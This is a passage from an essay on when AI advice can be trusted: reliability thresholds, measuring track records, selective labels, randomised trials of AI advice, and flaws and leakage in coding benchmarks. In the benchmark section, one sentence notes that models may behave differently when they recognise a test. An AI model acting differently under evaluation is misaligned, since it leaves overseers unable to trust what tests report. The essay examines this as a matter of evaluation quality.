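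### The reader is part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think that Durán and Formanek define the belief-forming process too narrowly, because someone still has to read and interpret the computer's output. Their example is a rescue robot that police officers could send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might show "door, 100%". A developer who knows the software's limits would treat this with some caution, while an inexperienced officer might conclude that the object is certainly a door. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the officer.

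The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose the screen shows "low urgency, 97%" for a two-year-old with a fever. A nurse who knows that the company tested the system only on adults will examine the child herself, but a temporary nurse on his first shift may rely on the rating. If he does this often, many more of his beliefs than hers will be false, although they use the same software.

Durán had acknowledged in a 2025 footnote that the process is broader than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt point out that he didn't go into what follows from that. They accept that the software is still worth measuring alone, because the reliability of the whole process depends heavily on it. But the managers can't learn from the software's score how reliable triage will be, and they may be able to make triage more reliable through training, without changing the software. With a chatbot, the person is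 also involved at the start of the process. Mara decides what to tell it, so a study of how well it advises people who describe their situations fully and fairly might not apply to her.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Durán and Formanek describe a reliable process as one that produces trustworthy results most of the time, but they don't say how often. Humphreys later argued that no success rate is enough, because a single terrible error can show that a system doesn't provide knowledge. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the problem with the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4 but failed on the new rocket because a number for horizontal speed was too large for the space allotted to it.

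Durán accepts that this is a serious problem and proposes several responses. One is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions, since an error that recurs is probably systematic. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition systems, we should suspend our confidence until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If we were relying on the wrong evidence of reliability, we should replace it with better evidence. In other cases nobody has thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, an American system, wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. For such cases Durán relies on doctors and other outsiders to question the results.

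Durán also suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory could provide, and Durán seems right. That standard would require the clinic to stop listening to any nurse who had ever missed a heart attack. But Durán's responses mostly concern what to do after a serious error, and the managers also need to decide beforehand how many such errors they can accept.

Schmidt and Blatt's second amendment is more useful for this. They argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. They borrow a well-known example in which a man sees long queues at his bank on a Friday and plans to come back on Saturday, because he remembers it being open on a Saturday. If little depends on the visit, we would probably say he knows the bank will be open. If missing the visit would be disastrous, we would say he ought to check. Some philosophers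 reply that the stakes affect only what he should do, not what he knows. The clinic doesn't need to settle that dispute, since on either view it needs better evidence before it acts on a riskier answer.

Schmidt and Blatt give no formula, but elementary decision theory supplies one. Let p be the probability that the system is right when it classifies a patient as able to wait. Let M be the harm of making an emergency patient wait, and A the cost of seeing a patient at once who could have waited. The clinic should act on the answer only if the expected harm of doing so is smaller than the expected cost of ignoring it:

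(1 − p) × M < p × A, which is the same as p > M / (M + A)

If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment, an answer that a case isn't urgent must be right more than 99% of the time. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be when Mara asks which bus is quicker, more than 50% is enough. The threshold applies to one kind of answer, so an overall accuracy figure can't show whether the system meets it. Schmidt and Blatt add that the clinic may also need to check the rates for different social groups.

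This threshold differs from Raz's comparison. Suppose the system is right 98% of the time when it classifies a patient as able to wait, and the nurses are right 97% of the time. The system is then the better judge, but neither reaches 99%, so the clinic should see these patients promptly whatever either recommends. If it has too few doctors for that, each unnecessary urgent appointment delays another patient. This raises A and lowers the threshold, so following the system may be the best the clinic can do.

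### Which process has the success rate

Any use of the system belongs to many types of process at once, and each type has its own success rate, though so far we have assumed a single rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She has formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She has also recognised a maple from an experience typical of maple leaves, which is more reliable still. And since a window pane is a solid object, she has identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. Reliabilists have to say which of these rates determines whether her belief is justified.

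Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a principle instead of picking whichever type gives the intuitive answer in each case. It must also sort justified beliefs from unjustified ones plausibly, without tacitly relying on some other theory of justification. They look for one in common sense, science and the context of each judgement, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

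The same problem arises with AI. Suppose the triage system is right for 92% of all patients, 96% of adults, 71% of small children, and 85% of patients whose symptoms are typed in by a receptionist. One night a receptionist types in a three-year-old's symptoms. Each of these figures describes the process, and so would a figure for the underlying language model on medical questions in general, or for that model with the company's instructions. If we narrow the type until it includes only this child on this night, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and we can't know which until later. A very broad type doesn't help either. Koskinen describes a colourful printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the photograph. A classifier could be very reliable on ordinary photographs and nearly useless on those that include the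 patch.

The clinic can choose a type without a complete theory of justification. It can use the narrowest type that reflects differences known to affect the system's accuracy and still includes enough cases to measure it. If the system was right about 36 of 40 small children, its true success rate for them could easily be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. If it was right about 3,600 of 4,000, the range would be about 89% to 91%. The managers should also fix the types before they see the results, which is a practical version of Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle. Otherwise the supplier could search the data afterwards and advertise whichever group made its product look best.

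Two sensible teams could still choose different types and disagree about the same child, so this doesn't solve the philosophical problem. But the managers can learn very little from a supplier's claim that its system is "95% accurate" until they know which model and instructions the system used, who typed in the symptoms, and which patients the figure covers.

### Whether someone has to answer for it

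Koskinen objects that reliability is the wrong thing to look for, or at least not the only thing. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because they can trust those colleagues. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because a colleague who fakes her data betrays the people who trusted her, while people who rely on a broken thermometer are only disappointed. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that there is no such person for an essentially opaque AI system. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use these systems, but says they leave out responsibility.

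Peters replies that people often take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. The parents of a three-year-old can't explain everything he does, and his brain is more complex than any AI system, but they have to pay if he breaks a neighbour's window. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, which is why science has checks such as peer review and replication. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably. He adds that Koskinen's standard could let developers escape blame, since they could always say that nobody understood the product.

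In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) discusses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that the system is reliable in a given context, and they need trustworthy people to have tested it properly, but they don't have to trust the system itself.

Peters and Ortmann seem right that someone can answer for a system without understanding every calculation. The clinic's managers can tell a family who tested the system, what the tests found and why they judged the risk acceptable. Koskinen's worry about values is harder to dismiss. Instruments have value judgements built into them, and an opaque system may contain some that nobody made deliberately. For example, a triage system trained on old records may have learned to rate women's chest pain as less serious. The managers can measure and correct this, but only if someone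 thinks to look for it.

### Evidence the user cannot see

Mara can't test a chatbot on hundreds of people, and neither can most users. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think most people must depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves monitored by other experts. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, a document that lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. The certifier therefore still needs some transparency, though far less than a full explanation of each answer. The certifier should also examine how users understand the system, and might run something like a clinical trial.

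It is less clear whether evidence that only a certifier understands could satisfy Raz's knowability condition, which requires that people can form a reliable belief about who has authority. In Goldman's original theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no idea why. Suppose Mara trusts a chatbot because a friend recommended it, and this friend only recommends good advisers. Her trust comes from a reliable process, so in one sense it isn't haphazard. But she would feel just as sure if her friend had terrible judgement, and nothing she knows would help her tell the difference.

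Schmidt and Blatt's hybrid view fits Raz better. It requires that the process in fact be reliable and that people who rely on it responsibly have reasons to think so. Kirby reads Raz as requiring only that people be able to make the inquiry. If the only good study of a chatbot is locked in its developer's files, Mara has no way to find it, so the condition fails for her however good the study is. If an independent certifier has examined the study and published its verdict, she can find the verdict and ask who pays the certifier and whether it has ever failed a product. She still has to trust someone, but she has a better reason to do so than the chatbot's manner.

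A verdict is useful to her only if it states the domain it covers, the threshold the system had to meet and who did the checking. For the clinic, it might read: "For adults whose symptoms were entered by a trained nurse, this version of the system was right in at least 99% of the cases it classified as able to wait. A hospital statistician with no ties to the supplier did the count." The managers would still need the same figure for their own nurses. Such a statement would be much harder to write for Mara's chatbot, because someone would first have to find out which of the people who took its advice were right to take it.

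## What a track record proves when outcomes are few, late or never observed

Before a certifier can say that a system is right at least 99% of the time, somebody has to check a lot of its answers. Checking is easiest at a place like the clinic, where many of the right answers become known quickly.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the managers want to know whether the triage system sorts patients correctly more often than the nurses do. Let p₁ be the system's true success rate and p₂ the nurses'. If the two sort different patients, a standard formula gives the number of cases that each must judge:

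n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The managers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance), and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80% power). If the system is right 85% of the time and the nurses 80%, the part in square brackets is 0.2875 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each side has to judge about 900 patients.

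The managers need fewer patients if both sides sort the same ones. Patients whom both sort correctly, or both sort wrongly, make no difference to the comparison. If exactly one side is right about a share d of the patients, the formula is roughly:

n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If only the system is right for 10% of patients and only the nurses are right for 5%, d is 15% and about 470 patients are enough. Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable, but they also reduce the number of patients this comparison needs. If the errors were independent, d would be 29% and the managers would again need about 900 patients.

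A clinic that sees 40 patients a day could collect 470 cases in under two weeks. But the managers care most about emergencies, which are rare. If 2% of patients are emergencies, and the two sides recognise 85% and 80% of them, the managers need 470 emergencies. Collecting that many would take 23,500 patients, or more than a year and a half.

Even if the managers find no errors, the system may still make some. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the system classifies 300 patients as able to wait and none turns out to be an emergency, it could still misclassify up to about 1% of such patients, which only just meets the 99% threshold from the earlier example. If the managers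 find one missed emergency, they need about 475 patients to support the same claim.

Mara has far less evidence. Over a year she might ask her chatbot 20 work questions whose answers she can check, such as how much notice she must give. If it gets 17 right, its true success rate on such questions could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. These questions are also easier than the one she cares about, which is whether to leave a job. On that question she has one recommendation and no outcome to check it against.

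### When the outcome comes late

People who can't wait for an outcome often measure something that arrives sooner, which medical researchers call a surrogate outcome. The clinic's managers could count how often the doctor on duty agrees with the system's rating, which they would know within the hour. But if the doctor sees the rating first, agreement may show only that he trusted it. They could instead count the patients who come back within two days. But if the clinic missed a patient's illness and she went to a different hospital, the clinic would record her as a success.

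A stand-in can mislead even if it usually goes together with the outcome. Perhaps people with higher salaries tend to be more content. If the chatbot steers Mara into a better-paid job with hours she hates, her salary will rise even though her life gets worse. Salary would be a good stand-in only if it reflected all the important ways the advice affects her.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) found that early results can mislead in either direction. He had people toss a coin online to help settle a hard decision, then asked how happy they were after two months and after six. Going on a diet seemed to raise happiness by about 0.75 points on a ten-point scale at two months, but by six months the estimate had dropped to 0.15, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the estimated benefit of making a change rose from 0.55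 points at two months, also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, to 2.15 at six. Someone who stopped after two months would have concluded that dieting makes people happier and that there was little evidence either way about the big changes.

Fewer people answered the second survey, so some of the shift may be due to chance or to who replied. Six months is also early to judge a career change, since it could take several years for Mara's new job to look like a mistake or a success.

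### When good advice turns out badly

Good advice can lead to a bad result. The chatbot might recommend a new employer that looks sound based on everything anyone could have known, and the employer's largest customer might go bankrupt a month after Mara arrives. Bad advice can also turn out well by luck. One result is therefore weak evidence of an adviser's quality, and researchers have to average over many people before the luck cancels out.

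Errors in the records have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of the hospital's discharge letters are wrong about whether a patient needed urgent care, and that these errors are unrelated to how the system or the nurses sorted the patient. A system that is right 85% of the time will appear right 78% of the time, and nurses who are right 80% of the time will appear right 74% of the time. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the number of patients each side must judge doubles, from about 900 to about 1,800.

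For outcomes on a scale, such as happiness or income, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 7.85 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average difference the advice makes, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's outcomes vary from all causes. In Levitt's data, half a point of happiness was nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. To detect a benefit of that size, researchers would need about 390 people who follow the advice and 390 who don't. If outcomes varied twice as much, researchers would need four times as many people.

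Even these figures hold only if everyone in the first group follows the advice. If the advice changes the behaviour of only one person in ten, the average difference between the groups is a tenth as large, and researchers need a hundred times as many people to detect it.

### The outcome nobody sees

Larger samples can reduce noise and waiting can solve delay, but neither can show how things would have gone if a person had chosen differently. Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, one for each option. Let Y(1) be how Mara's life goes if she leaves her job and Y(0) how it goes if she stays. The effect of leaving is Y(1) − Y(0). She lives through only one of these outcomes, and the other is her counterfactual outcome.

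She can't simply compare people who left their jobs with people who stayed, because the two groups differ in other ways. Two months into Levitt's study, people who had made a change of any kind were about 0.45 points happier than people who hadn't. When he used the coin toss to isolate the effect of the change itself, the estimate was only 0.04.

The counterfactual problem also distorts track records. In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that a court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The paper calls this the selective labels problem because the judge's choices determine which cases get a "label", meaning a known outcome.

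Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would have released those 700 and another 100. The court knows how the 700 behaved, but not whether any of the other 100 would have come back for trial. It can't infer this from the 700, because the judge presumably detained the people who seemed most worrying, perhaps because of something in their manner that no database records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the same decision system people want to improve.

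The clinic has this problem whenever a nurse sends somebody home. If a man with mild chest pain leaves without seeing a doctor, he isn't tested at a hospital. The system may have been right to rate him as urgent, but the managers have no diagnosis to check that rating against.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100, a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases to them roughly at random. Researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed their hearings. They can let an algorithm pick 10 of those 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed their hearings, it chose better than the strict judge. This works only if the two judges see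 similar defendants and the lenient judge was no better than the strict one at spotting the riskiest people.

The method provides no evidence about people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling such gaps by learning from the experts' consistent decisions where there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. That may be a sensible way to train an algorithm, but it is much less useful for testing whether the algorithm judges better than the experts, because it counts any departure from their consensus as an error.

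### Randomising the advice

An institution can avoid relying on differences between judges by randomly choosing which cases get the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing, a judge either releases the person without a deposit or requires cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Another rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and the analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

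A judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to release somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, which the researchers can see. The other is to require bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it, which they can't see. But because they assigned the advice at random, the share of arrestees who would have behaved well is the same in both halves, apart from chance. The judge either releases each of these people or requires bail from them, so any rise in one group must equal the fall in the other:

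change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

Suppose the judge correctly releases 60% of all arrestees without the advice and 63% with it (the figures are invented). The advice has then reduced unnecessary bail by three percentage points, and the researchers can calculate this without knowing how common unnecessary bail was before. They then add the change in wrongful releases, weighting each mistake by how bad it is, much as the clinic did when it set its threshold.

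Besides a random split, this reasoning requires that arrestees not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, because knowing might change how they behave. The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases, which would be hard to guarantee at the clinic. A nurse who sees the system's ratings for half her patients may learn how it rates them and apply that to the rest, which would make the advice seem less useful than it is. The managers could instead give the system to only some nurses, but one clinic probably doesn't employ enough nurses for that comparison.

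In Dane County, the advice had little effect. The judge departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when he or she had not seen it and about 25% when he or she had, and seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. The researchers estimated that showing the recommendation only for arrestees with the highest risk scores would reduce mistakes about new crimes by roughly one percentage point.

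Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the formula would have done alone. They couldn't calculate this exactly, because the formula would have released some people from whom the judge required bail. But they could work out the best and worst results consistent with the data, and this range narrows as the formula and the judge agree more often. It was narrow enough to show that the formula would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model, given the same facts about each person.

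These interim results come from about 40% of the trial's cases in a single county, and the judge may have learned things at the hearing that weren't available to the formula or Llama 3. Judges elsewhere may benefit more from advice. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will misbehave.

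The method also ignores whether a decision made a difference, which is part of what makes a decision right. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released without it, even if he would also have offended after paying it. The clinic would likewise count a patient as rightly urgent if she would have got worse in the waiting room, even if no doctor could have helped her. To separate these cases from the ones in which the decision made a difference, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same person under each decision, which takes stronger assumptions.

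Trials of chatbot advice use much the same design with ordinary users, so they too can measure only average effects.

### Randomising the decision

A more direct approach is to randomise the choice itself. As Levitt notes, researchers can't force people to quit their jobs or leave their spouses. Doing so wouldn't have taught him much anyway, because he wanted to know how such a change affects people who are already wondering whether to make it. In 2013 he set up a website where people who were having trouble with a decision could toss a coin. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. Heads generally meant making the change, and tails meant making no change for at least two months.

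Many participants ignored the coin. For important decisions, heads made people only 11 percentage points more likely than tails to make the change. That was enough for Levitt to estimate its effect:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Six months after tossing a coin for an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on average than people who got tails. Most people in both groups would have made the same choice whichever side came up, so under the formula the whole difference comes from the 11.2% whose choice depended on the coin. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives a benefit of about 2.15 points for each of them on average.

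This estimate is valid only if the coin affected happiness solely by changing what people did. A woman who got heads but stayed in her job might have felt like a coward for six months, which would break the assumption. Unhappy people might also have been less willing to answer the survey, but this would bias the estimate only if it happened more after heads than after tails, or the reverse. Levitt compared participants' answers with those of friends and relatives and found no clear sign of strong bias of that kind.

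Dividing by such a small number also magnifies the noise. For quitting a job, the estimated benefit at six months was 5.2 points, but the data were consistent with anything from about 0.7 to 9.7. For moving house, the coin had almost no effect on whether people had moved after two months. The formula implied that moving raised happiness by 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451, which makes the estimate meaningless.

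The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. The estimates also apply only to people so undecided that a coin flip could sway them. If Mara is that undecided, the study gives her some reason to lean towards leaving, but she can't learn from it whether she is one of the people for whom leaving would go badly.

It also doesn't show that her chatbot is a good judge. A chatbot that told everyone to leave would have had an excellent record with these participants without distinguishing between them. To test for good judgement, researchers could record a chatbot's recommendation before each toss, then check whether leaving helped the people it had told to leave more than those it had told to stay. Since 2,186 tosses gave such an imprecise estimate of one average effect, comparing two effects would take many thousands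 more tosses.

The clinic couldn't randomise patients with suspected heart attacks. At most, it could randomise patients when the nurses and the system disagree and either choice seems safe, which would leave out the cases it most needs to know about.

### Simulating the results of advice

Researchers can also calculate what would happen to people who followed the advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write to a chatbot about their finances. Each wrote one message describing their situation, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people following advice from GPT-5.2, a language model OpenAI has since replaced, from age 22 onward.

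For each simulated person and each year, the program picked messages written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the figures to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied with advice, and a second model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew the year's events at random, including pay rises, job losses and market returns.

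The simulation deals with all three obstacles. The researchers don't have to wait a lifetime for results, and they can average over as many lives as they can run. They can also give the same simulated person the same job losses and market crashes under two kinds of advice, and see both outcomes. But they have to assume that the simulated economy resembles the real one and that people do exactly what the chatbot recommends.

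They also have to decide what counts as doing well, and for this they use economists' life-cycle theory, in which people try to get the most satisfaction from spending over their whole lives. Under this theory, people should generally save while they are earning, keep spending steady when their income falls, and hold a smaller share of their wealth in stocks as they age.

By this standard, the advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. A third of respondents owned no stocks, while over 99% of the simulated people eventually owned some. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly all the simulated people had built up substantial savings by age 30.

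This isn't quite Raz's comparison, because the simulated people follow the advice every year without fail, while the respondents had presumably ignored plenty of good advice from other sources. A person who followed a decent book on personal finance for forty years might do just as well. De Silva told Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, that AI is better than the way many people make decisions, such as talking to friends and family, but the simulation didn't test their advice.

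The advice also departed from the theory in places. When simulated people lost their jobs, they cut their spending by about half even though they had savings. Under the theory, they would have cut it very little. The simulated people also saved so much that Choukhmane and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour only by assuming that people value spending next year about 4% more than spending now. GPT-5.2 may have been too cautious, or it may have been helping people who would otherwise save too little. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed one of their own, the advice came closer to the theory on spending and saving.

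GPT-5.2's advice also differed by the gender of the person who wrote the messages. Simulated people whose messages came from women had about $60,000, or 4%, less at age 60 than those whose messages came from men, because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less of their money into stocks. To find out why, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. For these messages, GPT-5.2 recommended that women hold 1.46 percentage points less in stocks and other risky assets than men. About two-thirds of that gap (0.92 points) came from differences in what women and men wrote, and about one-third (0.54 points) came from GPT-5.2 responding differently to the same message when the label changed.

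It isn't clear that the women got worse advice. Stocks are risky, and a woman who would lie awake during a market crash may have good reason to own fewer of them. GPT-5.2's advice might have reflected a reasonable guess about risk tolerance or a stereotype, and Choukhmane and colleagues say they can't tell which. The part of the difference that came from the label is still troubling, because two people who describe the same circumstances and ask for the same thing can get different advice.

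The choice of standard also matters when a mother wishes to leave money to her children. The researchers' model gives that wish no weight, because people in the model get satisfaction only from their own spending. By Raz's standard, the wish can give her a reason to save more than the theory recommends.

A similar simulation could help Mara compare her savings and pension if she leaves or stays. But it couldn't show which choice is better for her overall without a theory of a good working life, and economists' life-cycle theory doesn't include one.

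## Tests with known answers and the unevenness of AI competence

A benchmark's developers settle the right answers before testing any model, so nobody has to wait years for outcomes to show whether an answer was good. But a score shows only roughly what share of questions of that type the model gets right when testers ask them in that way.

### What a score supports

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and changes the code to fix it. A program then runs tests on the result. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, call it one of the best public tests of its kind but note that it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. A high score is therefore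 good evidence that a model can make simple repairs to well-known software, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new program.

The way testers run a test also affects the score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same test, depending on the settings. When Epoch AI upgraded the software that gives models their tools and runs their commands, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly.

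A fix that passes the tests may still be poor. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four programmers who maintain three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed. The programmers would not have accepted many of the fixes.

Scores also go out of date quickly. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very hard set of questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. By mid-2026, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, then a record. That November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for a newer version.

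These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer version could use tools and Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions. But anyone who concluded in early 2025 that AI couldn't answer expert questions, and never checked again, would now be badly wrong.

### How a test goes wrong

A high score can also mislead if the answer key is faulty or the answers have leaked. OpenAI tried to prevent faulty answer keys when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. But *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later review of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

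In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for three. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed, even if every unaudited problem was sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%.

Flaws like these make scores too low, but scores can also be too high because answers have leaked. The problems and their solutions are public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem. If 16% of the problems are nearly impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a score much above 84% probably reflects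 leaked answers rather than better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew its support within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of all its tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, according to NeuronFeed, a site that summarised the audit. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken but a model passed them anyway. Some of the checks were too lenient, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

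A flawed test can still be useful for ranking models. When Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Stable rankings are reassuring for somebody choosing between two chatbots, but less helpful for Raz's comparison between the AI and a person. The clinic's managers need to know how often the system is right, because their nurses never took the same test.

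Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would disclose what audits had found, which unstated requirements the tests assume and whether answers had leaked. They would also report a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch AI has begun a similar effort with a series of reviews of benchmark quality, announced by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

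Programming should be one of the easier skills to test, because people can run a program and see whether it works. Good judgement is much harder. According to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, researchers who examined more than 440 benchmarks found weaknesses in almost all of them. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a summary of the same review, reports that roughly half tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear and uncontested definition. Mara has at least as much reason to be wary of a chatbot's score for "wisdom" or "life advice". Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

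### Good at one task and bad at the next

AI systems do well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar or easier to people, so even an accurate score on one task may reveal little about performance on the next. The best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2026. They ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then a leading model.

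On tasks within GPT-4's range, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On a task the researchers had chosen to be outside that range, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

In Raz's terms, a consultant could have had good reason to rely on GPT-4 for one task and not for another that seemed no harder. But the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the trial can't show how common such tasks were in consultants' work. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the boundary they found has probably moved.

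Ethan Mollick (2026), who co-wrote the consultants' study, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness is no longer mainly a matter of simple errors or invented facts. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a site covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it, partly with other AI systems. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a childish game. The model also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them itself.

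These are one expert's impressions of a few projects, but measurements are also mixed. Stewart reports that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly, while a new Epoch AI test showed that they can't yet automate AI research.

If Mollick is right, the change is only partly good for Mara. She could catch an invented law by looking it up, but she has no similar way to check for poor judgement, and her question is mostly one of judgement. A chatbot might describe her pension and notice period perfectly and still give too little weight to how much she would miss her colleagues.

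### Why people misjudge what an AI can do

People normally infer one another's abilities from the ones they have already seen. If a colleague can solve multivariable calculus problems, she can almost certainly do long division, because people learn the easier skill first and use it in the harder one. We make this inference automatically, but it's much less safe with an AI system, which may have learned the two skills separately or learned only one.

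Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. They give an example in which a better model does worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while the better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying the first model, she correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the second model do advanced calculus, she assumes it can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The better model has a success rate of 67% on the questions she gave it, compared with 100% for the weaker one, because she expected too much of it. A benchmark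 with a fixed set of questions would never reveal this problem.

To find out how people form such expectations, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the change could be wrong. For instance, people who saw a correct calculation of an economic quantity became more confident that the model could also do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong.

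The researchers then trained a small language model to predict people's revised estimates, and compared the predictions with the actual answers of eight models. For each question, they scored the match between expectation and performance as:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

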